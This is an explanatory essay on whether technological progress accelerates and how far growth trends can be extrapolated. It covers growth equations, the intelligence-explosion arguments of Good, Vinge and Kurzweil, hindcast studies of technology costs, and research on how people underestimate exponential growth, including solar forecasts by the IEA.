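# Accelerating technological change and the limits of long-range forecasting

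## What does it mean for technological change to speed up on its own?

Technological forecasting means estimating what machines and methods will be able to do at a future date, and what they will cost. Forecasters often extrapolate, which means they find a pattern in past data and extend it. Extrapolation requires a series of measurements and the assumption that whatever produced the pattern will keep producing it, but little theory. Anyone who plans a factory or a power grid years ahead relies on extrapolation to some degree.

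Accelerating change is the idea that the pace of technological improvement may itself rise, because people use technology to make better technology. A forecast that assumes the old pace would then be too low. Improvement can also slow as a technology nears some limit, which makes the forecast too high. A lasting change in the growth rate, upward or downward, is called a bend. How far ahead extrapolation remains useful depends on whether a bend comes, when it comes, and how sharp it is.

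### Fast growth and accelerating growth

People use "accelerating" to mean either that a quantity increases by more in each period than in the one before, or that its growth rate rises. The growth rate of a technological measure, such as calculations per second per dollar, is its proportional increase per unit of time. A rise from 100 to 140 within a year is a growth rate of 40% a year, and so is a rise from 1,000 to 1,400. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, and therefore a constant doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every two years goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Each increase is larger than the last, so the quantity is accelerating in the everyday sense, but its growth rate is constant.

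In faster-than-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shorten. This is easy to confuse with exponential growth on an ordinary chart, where both curve upward. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100), exponential growth is a straight line, while faster-than-exponential growth still curves upward.

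Both kinds appear in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001). Kurzweil claimed that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that a century's worth of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. A rate that doubles every ten years is consistent with plain exponential growth, though he also claimed that the acceleration was itself growing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, and the line curved upward. By his estimate, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year when he wrote. If the series is sound, computing speed per dollar grew faster than exponentially.

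Whether technological change is speeding up depends on what one measures and in what units. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that for any scale on which machine intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. Anyone who claims that technology is accelerating therefore needs to name a quantity and give a reason to care about it in those units.

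### The growth equation

A single equation covers slow, steady and runaway growth:

dA/dt = aA^(1+b)

Here A is the level of the technology, t is time in years, and a is the growth rate when A equals 1. The exponent b is the feedback strength, or how much each improvement in the technology speeds up the next. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, aA^b. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, so with b = 0.2 each doubling raises it by about 15%.

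In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this form to world population. The economist David Roodman applied it to world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), where he repeats their explanation of why b might differ from zero. If two populations each grow at 2% a year and never interact, their combined population also grows at 2%. Once people interact, population size affects the growth rate. They copy one another's inventions, which pushes b up, and compete for limited resources, which pushes it down.

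The solution takes one step of calculus. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, separate the variables, which here gives A^−(1+b) dA = a dt, and integrate both sides. From a starting level A₀, and for any b other than zero, the result is

A(t) = (A₀^−b − abt)^(−1/b)

and there are three cases:

- b = 0. The formula above does not apply, and the solution is A₀e^(at), which is exponential growth. The doubling time is about 0.69/a and never changes.
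- b above 0. The bracket shrinks as time passes and hits zero at t = A₀^−b/(ab). At that date A is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.
- b below 0. The bracket grows for ever. A keeps rising, with no ceiling, but more slowly than an exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

The value becomes infinite at a finite date because the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.2, starting from 1, the first doubling takes 1.85 years, the second 1.61, and the third 1.40, a reduction of about 13% each time. Infinitely many such intervals add up to only 14.3 years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so that date is best read as the latest point by which the equation must have stopped describing anything real.

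Growth can also be faster than exponential without any such date. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve keeps getting steeper but, as Roodman notes, never reaches infinity.

None of these curves levels off. For that, forecasters use the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling K:

dA/dt = aA(1 − A/K)

Its growth rate starts just under a, falls to half of a when the technology is halfway to the ceiling, and then approaches zero.

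Suppose three technologies start at 1 with a = 0.35 a year. That is a doubling time of just under two years, close to the pace Gordon Moore of Intel gave in the mid-1970s for the number of transistors on a chip. One technology grows exponentially, one has a feedback strength of 0.2, and one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic (b = 0.2) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
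| 3 | 2.86 | 3.25 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 33 | 412 | 25 |
| 14 | 134 | about 310 million | 58 |

In year 3 the hyperbolic value is 14% above the exponential one and the logistic value is 2% below it. By year 10 the hyperbolic value is sixteen times the logistic one. Year 14 falls about three and a half months before the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, while the logistic curve has just passed the midpoint of its climb. (A technology with b = −0.2 would stand at 2.6, 14 and 30 in the same years.)

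### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The best-known early statement of self-accelerating technology is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good (1962) had already proposed educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it for a larger and far more economical successor.

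In his famous passage, Good moves quickly from "could design better machines" to "explosion" without giving a rate of improvement. If each machine builds a better one, the gains might grow, stay level or peter out.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He called this event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt its effect first. They could once set their wilder inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into the unknowable. Yet Vinge got his own date range for the event, 2005 to 2030, largely by extrapolating the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described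 how the singularity might fail to happen. If brains are far more powerful than most estimates allow, or if machine minds are impossible for some other reason, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Without that feedback, improvement in hardware would level off.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he put forward in 1999 and expanded in a 2001 essay, is broader. It covers biological evolution and all of technology, including the long period before any thinking machine. The methods produced at one stage of progress help to create the next stage, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. Any single approach, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but another approach then takes over and the larger trend continues. By his count, this had already happened at least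 four times in computing. This is a serious answer to the objection that every exponential hits a limit, but it depends on a new approach being ready each time, which the earlier transitions do not guarantee. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but he does not expect it to be reached this century.

In the simplest version of Kurzweil's model, computing power is proportional to knowledge about computers, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially at a constant rate. To make the rate rise, he adds spending on computation, which he assumes grows exponentially over time. The extra acceleration therefore comes from an assumption about spending. He justifies it by arguing that success attracts money, but his equations do not include that link. The formula he published in 2001 is also not quite the double exponential he calls it,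 because its growth rate rises only linearly. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his next book on the subject (2005), sets out the equation again and arrives at a double exponential.

The same appendix shows that the outcome depends on the exact form of the feedback. If knowledge grows in proportion to any power of itself above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and prefers a weaker feedback, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of knowledge. Knowledge then grows as a double exponential, which he says fits the data, and doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

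Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), separates three views that people often combine but that are incompatible for a forecaster. In its strong form, Kurzweil's position is that smooth curves let us date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's is that nothing after smarter-than-human minds is predictable, and Good's is that progress will outpace the old curve once such minds do the designing. Extending today's trend in computer power past that point to describe 2099 contradicts both Vinge and Good.

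### The argument in premises

Without any particular date or machine, the case against relying on long extrapolations comes to this:

1. Progress feeds on itself: better technology helps people to develop still better technology.
2. Past growth rates may therefore understate future ones.
3. Past data do not reveal how strong the feedback is, or where its limits lie.
4. Long-range plans depend on extrapolation.

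If all four hold, a long-range plan may rest on a growth rate that will be wrong by the time the plan matures. The assumed rate could be too high because of an unknown limit or too low because of an unknown feedback, and either error can spoil the plan just as thoroughly.

Technological progress helps produce further progress, which is hardly disputed. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 Kurzweil could point, in Edge's *What's Your Law?*, to workstations that worked out many details of the next generation's design. This feedback alone doesn't necessarily raise the growth rate. In Kurzweil's simplest model, knowledge and computing power can improve each other indefinitely while the growth rate stays constant. The rate rises only if b is above zero, meaning that the help from better tools outweighs whatever makes the next improvement harder to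 find.

Chalmers calls the corresponding assumption for AI a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He argues that it could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. To illustrate diminishing returns, he imagines a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Compounded over infinitely many generations, these gains total only about 21%, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine builds a better one.

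The feedback may also run through several channels that differ in strength and speed. For AI, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production.

**Past rates may understate future ones.** This is true as long as nobody can rule out a positive b over the forecast period. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that past rates do understate future ones, saying that the last 20 years are a poor guide to the next 20. That claim is true only if the feedback stays positive and meets no limit along the way.

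Long-run economic data make the bold version hard to accept as a general law. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a pace Roodman calls remarkably steady, even though people spent those two centuries using technology to improve technology. But Roodman also points out that in standard growth models, once every input responds to the others, steady growth essentially never occurs unless the modeller assumes it. Exponential growth requires b in the growth equation to be exactly zero, and no equally simple theory explains why it should be. He therefore can't rule out that the steady stretch is a temporary departure from faster-than-exponential growth, or a transition to something slower. This makes the steady record weaker evidence about future growth than it looks.

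**A short or noisy series of past data does not reveal the feedback's strength or its limits.** A long and accurate series does narrow the range. In the worked example, halving the feedback strength from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the year-3 value only from 3.25 to 3.03, but it moves the date when the value becomes infinite from year 14 to year 29. Ceilings are even harder to detect. Raising the logistic ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes the year-3 value only from 2.81 to 2.85.

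A deeper version of the premise would hold even with better measurement. Good and Vinge described machines taking over the work of design from people. If that change is still ahead, b will change when it happens, and earlier data do not contain the new value.

A long-range plan depends on extrapolation to the extent that it commits resources now, its success depends on the state of technology later, and it is hard to revise in between. Kurzweil took up the subject largely for this reason. As an inventor, he realised that an invention has to make sense when it is finished, and that the world has generally changed by then, three or four years after the start. Over three years, the curves in the worked example differ by at most 16%, which most projects could absorb. But a ten-year project that needed the level to be near 33 would find it at 25 or at 412.

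## How far ahead can steady exponential growth be forecast?

In the worked example above, forecasts went wrong because of a feedback or a ceiling. Many technologies have shown no clear sign of either for decades. This is a serious objection to the whole argument, because steady exponential growth is among the easier things to extrapolate, requiring only the present level and the growth rate.

### Errors of level and errors of date

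Even when growth is steady, an error in the estimated growth rate compounds. Suppose two forecasters agree on today's level of a technology, but one puts its doubling time at seven months and the other at four. Over five years, the first expects 8.6 doublings, or 380-fold growth. The second expects 15 doublings, or 32,768-fold growth, which is 86 times as much. Over ten years, the gap widens to about 7,400-fold.

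Two forecasts that assume doubling times of seven and four months differ by a factor of 86 after five years. They differ far less about when the technology will reach 1,000 times its present level. That takes about ten doublings, or 70 months in the first forecast and 40 in the second, though a difference of two and a half years may still matter a great deal.

The same equation can be used to forecast how much something will grow by a given date or when it will reach a given size. With a doubling time d, growth after a time t is 2^(t/d), so the effect of an error in d compounds with every further year. The time needed to grow by a factor R is d × log₂R, which is proportional to d. The forecasters' doubling times of seven and four months therefore give waits in the ratio of seven to four, whatever the target. For million-fold growth, the waits would be about 140 months and 80 months.

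Forecasting when a technology will reach a given level is not always safer than forecasting its level on a given date, though. If a cost halves only every seven years, an error of a factor of two in its level means an error of seven years in the date. And if growth levels off below the target, the technology never reaches it. A forecaster who mistook the earlier technology with a ceiling of 100 for the exponential one would forecast a level of 134 for year 14. That is 2.3 times the actual level in that year, and the technology would never reach 134.

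### A test on 53 technologies

How steady real growth rates are is an empirical matter. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the unit costs of technologies from transistors to beer. They start from a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of each technology falls exponentially with time at its own rate, and add random shocks:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

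Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, and μ, the drift, is the average change in y per year, which is negative for an improving technology. The last term, n, is a random shock with standard deviation K, roughly its typical size. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

The more traditional method fits a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and assumes that the cost will return to the line after any deviation. Farmer and Lafond instead model the cost as a random walk, in which shocks last. If a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's progress starts from the higher cost. They therefore start their forecast from the latest observation and extend it by the average yearly change over the last m years.

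For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true rate exactly. The second comes from misjudging the rate, an error that the forecast repeats every year. The two are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back. Beyond that point the misjudged rate does most of the damage. (A further correction, for having to estimate K, matters only when m is small.)

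Taking the square root gives the typical error, here in multiples of one year's typical shock:

| Years ahead | 5 past yearly changes | 16 past yearly changes | 33 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

A longer record hardly helps with next year's cost, but it almost halves the error at 20 years.

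Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by more than half each year, the cost of transistors by about 39%, and the cost of milk in the United States by 2%. Many of the series cover only 15 or 20 years.

They then ran hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made using only earlier data. For each technology they took a past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the series. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

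The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond account for the excess by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They set the strength of this carry-over at 0.63, the value that best reproduces the errors. The average estimate from the individual series was only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that lower value. The width of their forecast ranges therefore depends on a number fitted to the same hindcasts that it explains, which is a weakness, although this single number matched the errors well at nearly all of the 20 horizons tested. Costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, but few series are long enough to test such horizons.

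### The solar forecast and its range

A watt of solar module capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the price was falling by about 10% a year, with a typical yearly shock of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or about 15%. Their formula gives a middle forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

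The forecast was therefore fairly reliable about the direction of change, but not about its size. The top of the range is about 60 times the bottom, even with 33 years of data on a technology with one of the better-known trends. Drawing only the middle line would have hidden this uncertainty without reducing it, so the width of the range is not a defect of the method.

Farmer and Lafond also estimate when solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price stayed flat on average. They expect the two prices to cross after about 11 years, in 2024. But a few bad years for solar could delay the crossing considerably, because a price falling 10% a year takes a long time to recover from a setback.

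The formula can also be used to calculate how far ahead a forecast is useful, given how precise it must be. Suppose a planner needs a forecast to be within a factor of two of the actual level about two times in three. On Farmer and Lafond's estimates, including the carry-over, forecasts meet that standard for about nine years for solar modules, but only about two years for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

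DRAM's cost is harder to forecast than that of solar modules because it falls faster, by about 36% a year. Across the 53 technologies, those that improve faster also have larger shocks, almost in proportion. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this, but suggest either that it reflects a trade-off between risk and return in investment or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. However, the date at which DRAM will reach a given cost is easier to forecast than the equivalent date for solar modules. Ten years ahead, the typical error in DRAM's cost is a factor of about six, which equals four years of progress. For solar modules, the error is a factor of about two, which equals seven years of progress. The date at which a fast-improving technology will reach a given cost can therefore be comparatively easy to forecast even if its cost in a given year is not, as long as it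 keeps improving quickly.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law in this general form relates progress to time, while an older rule relates it to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes, proposed that unit cost falls by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubles. A common explanation is that people learn by doing.

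Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to test Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly behind. A formula combining the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

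The two laws forecast almost equally well because, as Devendra Sahal explained in 1979, they are the same law if cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year while cumulative production grows at 30%. Production then doubles every 2.3 years, and cost falls by about 21% in that time. A fall of 10% a year and a fall of 21% per doubling both fit the data perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case.

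The laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If production in the example slowed so that the cumulative total grew at 15% a year instead of 30%, costs would fall by 5% a year under Wright's law but still by 10% under Moore's law. Years of steady growth provide almost no evidence about which would happen. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record without knowing what the trend depends on, which they would need to know if conditions changed.

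In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) restate Wright's law so that the yearly change in cost depends on the yearly change in cumulative production plus a shock, and test it on 51 products and technologies. As with Moore's law, the squared forecast error has one part from future shocks and another from misjudging the trend. Under Wright's law, the second part depends on how future production growth compares with past growth. If production grows twice as fast as it used to, that part becomes four times as large. Cost forecasts are therefore less certain when an industry's production grows faster than it used to than when it continues at its past rate, even if Wright's law holds exactly.

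Uneven growth in past production has the opposite effect, because it lets the forecaster see how cost responds. In practice production usually grows exponentially and smoothly, so Wright's law gains little over Moore's. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is more convenient and just as good for business-as-usual forecasts, while Wright's law is useful for policy if production does drive costs down. This is hard to check because lower prices also raise demand, so falling costs may be partly causing the growth in production. They also cite work by Funk and Magee that found large improvements in technologies that companies had barely begun to produce. Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts also treat future production as known, which it would not be in a real forecast.

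Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, apply these methods to the decision of how quickly to replace fossil fuels. They note that most energy-economy models had underestimated how quickly people would install renewable energy and overestimated its cost. They tested their own method by hindcasts on more than 50 technologies, then used it to forecast a range of future costs for solar energy, wind energy, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). Each range depends on how much of the technology is built, because building more makes it cheaper. They include this uncertainty when they estimate the cost of the whole energy system in three scenarios. A rapid transition would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage.

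If Wright's law is causal, choosing a faster transition helps improve the technology, and waiting for solar power to get cheaper delays the fall in its price. If the law isn't causal, much of the saving would arrive anyway. The scenarios therefore depend on whether it is causal, which is the question hardest to settle from the historical data.

### The current state of the work

More elaborate curves do not always forecast better. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found that S-curves were about as accurate as a simple ARIMA model, one of a standard family of statistical models that includes the random walk with drift, and they recommended the simpler model. Their own machine-learning method did no better on established technologies, but on emerging ones its average percentage error was 18% lower than that of the next-best method.

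Much of this research comes from the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET Oxford), and *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of it. According to the institute, rates of progress in many technologies persist enough to be useful for forecasting, though it does not claim this for all of them. The group now also emphasizes ranges in its forecasts.

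In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast how widely people will use a technology, rather than what it will cost. They expect solar power to supply about 85 petawatt-hours (85 trillion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2050, about as much as all the useful energy people consume today. Their 90% range for solar runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16. For wind, it runs from 4 to 17, a factor of about four.

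The width of such a range depends on modelling choices as well as data. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), contains a version of the same research. Its middle forecast for solar power is similar, at about 80 petawatt-hours, but its 90% range runs from 13 to 470. In both versions, the middle forecast is above nearly all the scenarios in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A forecast whose range spans a factor of 16 or, in the thesis, 36 can still show that most official scenarios sit in the lower part of the plausible range.

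### Which technologies were in the tests?

These results answer the objection only for technologies like the ones tested. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data did not show a significant improvement. Among them were crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement using each technology's whole history, which a forecaster in 1970 would not have had. That forecaster might well have expected nuclear power to get cheaper. Hindcasts on the remaining 53 therefore measure how well forecasts work for technologies already known to have improved.

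The sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, which account for 39 of the 53 technologies, while only four are computer hardware. The chemical series stop early because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Nagy and colleagues chose technologies by the availability of data and required at least ten consecutive years of figures for a product that still did the same job. That requirement excludes inventions that failed early and products that changed beyond recognition. The Oxford work on S-curves has a similar filter, since Wagenvoort's thesis requires the data for each technology to cover a complete S-curve. Its forecasts apply to technologies that complete the curve, which a young technology may not do.

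Farmer and Lafond reasonably reply that much of their data is crude and that better measurement would probably reduce the errors. For example, the series treats television sets from 1950 and 1970 as the same unit, although they are different products. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what forecasters can achieve. They also removed half the technologies at random, 10,000 times over, and the errors grew with the horizon in the same way each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on a handful of technologies, though this test can't show how technologies that never entered the database would have affected it.

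### When the rate changes

The formula assumes that each technology's rate of improvement is constant. Farmer and Lafond test this by varying how much past data they use to make forecasts. If the rates drifted, adding older data would eventually stop improving the forecasts. But the errors kept falling as they extended the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they would if the rates were constant. The assumption is a decent approximation for most of these technologies over a few decades. It may not be over longer spans, and Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers have found faster-than-exponential improvement.

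Long-running trends sometimes break. The cost of building coal-fired power plants in the United States fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks, but those in their data add to the measured errors, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. This conclusion concerns the average over 53 technologies, so someone with a stake in all of them could rely on it, but someone building a coal plant in 1980 could not.

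The ranges leave room for a slowdown. If solar modules had stopped getting cheaper in 2013, the price in 2030 would have equalled the 2013 price, which is near the top of the forecast range but inside it. A complete stop can only cancel the progress that the forecaster expected, whereas a speed-up can exceed the forecast by any amount. In the worked example with a feedback strength of 0.2, the level was 12 times the exponential forecast in year 10 and more than two million times the forecast in year 14, a figure that no range based on past shocks would include.

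The best-known downward bend in computing is in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second. For decades, shrinking transistors increased speed and density and reduced power consumption, and people came to quote Moore's law as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. Intel's first Pentium processor ran at 60 megahertz in 1993 and its fastest Pentium 4 at 3,800 megahertz in 2004, a doubling time of just under two years. But engineers could no longer lower the voltage much as they shrank the transistors, so faster chips became too hot. Engineers instead put several processor cores on each chip.

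If the trend in clock speed had continued for ten years after 2004, it would have reached about 130 gigahertz in 2014. Desktop processors that year ran at 4 to 5 gigahertz. The same trend predicted 10 gigahertz by 2007, but the fastest desktop processors still peaked at about 6 in 2024, so the predicted date was at least 17 years too early and the error was still growing. While a technology keeps improving, it is easier to forecast when it will reach a given level than what level it will reach by a given date, but forecasting the date becomes harder once improvement nearly stops.

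Transistor counts, meanwhile, kept rising. Although both series came from the same industry and, for much of their history, from the same shrinking of components, whether an extrapolation held depended on which measure the forecaster chose. The additional transistors continued to benefit programs that could divide their work among many cores, but not those that needed one very fast core.

Farmer and Lafond's method would have given some warning. If clock speed was as erratic as their cost data suggest for a technology improving at that pace, 11 years of data would have given a 95% range for 2014 of about 4.5 to nearly 4,000 gigahertz. Actual speeds fell at the bottom edge of that range. But a range that wide would have been of very little use to a software company deciding in 2004 whether to redesign its programs for several cores or wait for a faster one.

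## Do people underestimate fast growth?

Farmer and Lafond used a formula to calculate compound growth. People who forecast by judgement have to estimate it in their heads, and in experiments most of them do it badly. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to project exponential growth too nearly in a straight line, which makes forecasts too low. If technology forecasters share this bias, their forecasts should mostly be too low, and planners could adjust for that.

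### Extrapolating by eye

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same rate the index would reach about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants answered less than half of that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) restates the model that described such answers. In the series y = e^(bx), each value is e^b times the last. People continued the series as though the multiplier were αe^(βb), with α at 1 or slightly above and β typically below 0.2, so they typically accounted for less than a fifth of the exponent. In the pollution series, b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person would multiply by 1.22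 each year instead of 2.72 and arrive at about 400. As the paper's title says, more data points did not help.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much less bias when growth was shown as a falling series rather than a rising one. Population growth, for example, can be shown as land per person, which falls, or as people per square kilometre, which rises. About a quarter of the participants who saw falling numbers gave the exponential answer.

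The figure of 22,000 is correct only if pollution keeps multiplying at the same rate for another five years. A participant who expected the government to step in before then would reasonably have given a lower answer. Low answers in the 1975 experiment could therefore reflect a failure to compound, doubt that the growth would last, or both.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) removed most of this ambiguity by stating the growth rate. In March 2020 they asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none studying science or engineering, about an imaginary country with 974 infections. Infections would grow by 26% a day, or double every three days, and would reach about a million in 30 days. Measures such as social distancing would slow this to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. Each student saw either growth rates or doubling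 times, and had to answer either in infections or in days, without a calculator. The table gives the median answer, followed by the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question (correct answer) | Growth as a daily rate | Growth as a doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days (about 1 million) | 15,000; 90% | 256,000; 67% |
| Days until 1 million infections (30) | 30; 42% | 30; 21% |
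| Infections avoided by the measures (about 985,000) | 8,600; 94% | 82,000; 87% |
| Days gained by the measures (about 50) | 60; 44% | 50; 36% |

When students who saw a daily growth rate were asked how many infections there would be after 30 days, their median answer was 15,000, too low by a factor of almost 70. When asked how long it would take to reach a million infections, their median answer was 30 days, which was correct. An error in the growth rate affects an estimated date less than an estimated number of infections, but this explains only part of the difference, since someone who expected 15,000 infections after 30 days should have expected a million after 76. People seem to approach the two questions differently. The correct answer may also have been easier to guess because it was a month, though students did nearly as well with the slower epidemic, where the correct answer was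 80 days and the medians were 90 and 80. Students who knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves.

### Does instruction help?

Earlier researchers had mostly found that instruction made little difference. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success with Americans in the second half of March 2020, as they report in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They first asked participants to guess the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses lay close to a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

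In a second study, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected the guesses. In a third, all participants learned the current count and the doubling time, then forecast the count 15 days ahead. Those who worked forward in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who guessed in one go. Because each step was one doubling long, the steps may have helped more by allowing simple arithmetic than by improving intuition. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) found a similar bias among German students that November, which a simple educational message also reduced.

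However, compounding correctly would not have produced an accurate forecast of the American epidemic. Confirmed cases rose from about 6,400 on 17 March to about 44,000 on 23 March. Doubling every three days would have taken them to 1.4 million by 7 April, while a straight line through the two counts would have reached about 140,000. The actual count was about 400,000, so the exponential forecast was about three and a half times the true figure and the linear forecast was just over a third of it.

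### Household finance

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in people's decisions about their own money. They used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people to estimate the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who estimated $1,200 might call that 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the debt shrinks with each payment and the borrower owes the whole $1,000 only for the first month.

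Households with more of this bias borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them. They also used financial advice more and gained more from it. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) notes that these households had lower net worth but no more long-term debt relative to their income.

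This evidence is less directly linked to exponential growth than the laboratory evidence. Compounding matters little over a single year, and most of the mistake in the example comes from overlooking the repayments, so the question may measure general skill with financial arithmetic. Still, the households' finances show the pattern we would expect if people tended to underestimate compound interest.

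### Solar power and the experts

The solar projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, looked remarkably like the answers of the students without calculators, even though professional forecasters have spreadsheets. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA's main scenario projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. Through most of the 2010s, new editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* started from the latest, higher capacity and then showed yearly installations staying roughly flat, so projected total capacity rose in a nearly straight line.

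Solar capacity had been growing by about 40% a year before 2009, and the IEA's figure for 2030 implied growth of 12% a year. Continued growth at 40% would have produced about 3,600 gigawatts by the end of 2024, almost twice the actual total of roughly 2,000. Steady growth towards the IEA's figure would have produced about 125 gigawatts, roughly a sixteenth of the actual total.

In the IEA's defence, it presented these figures as scenarios. The main one assumed only policies that governments had already adopted or, in later editions, announced, and part of the growth came from subsidies and Chinese factories that nobody had committed to when the IEA made its projections. That is a good reason for a low projection in 2009, but a weaker one for drawing the same flat line again after several years of underestimates.

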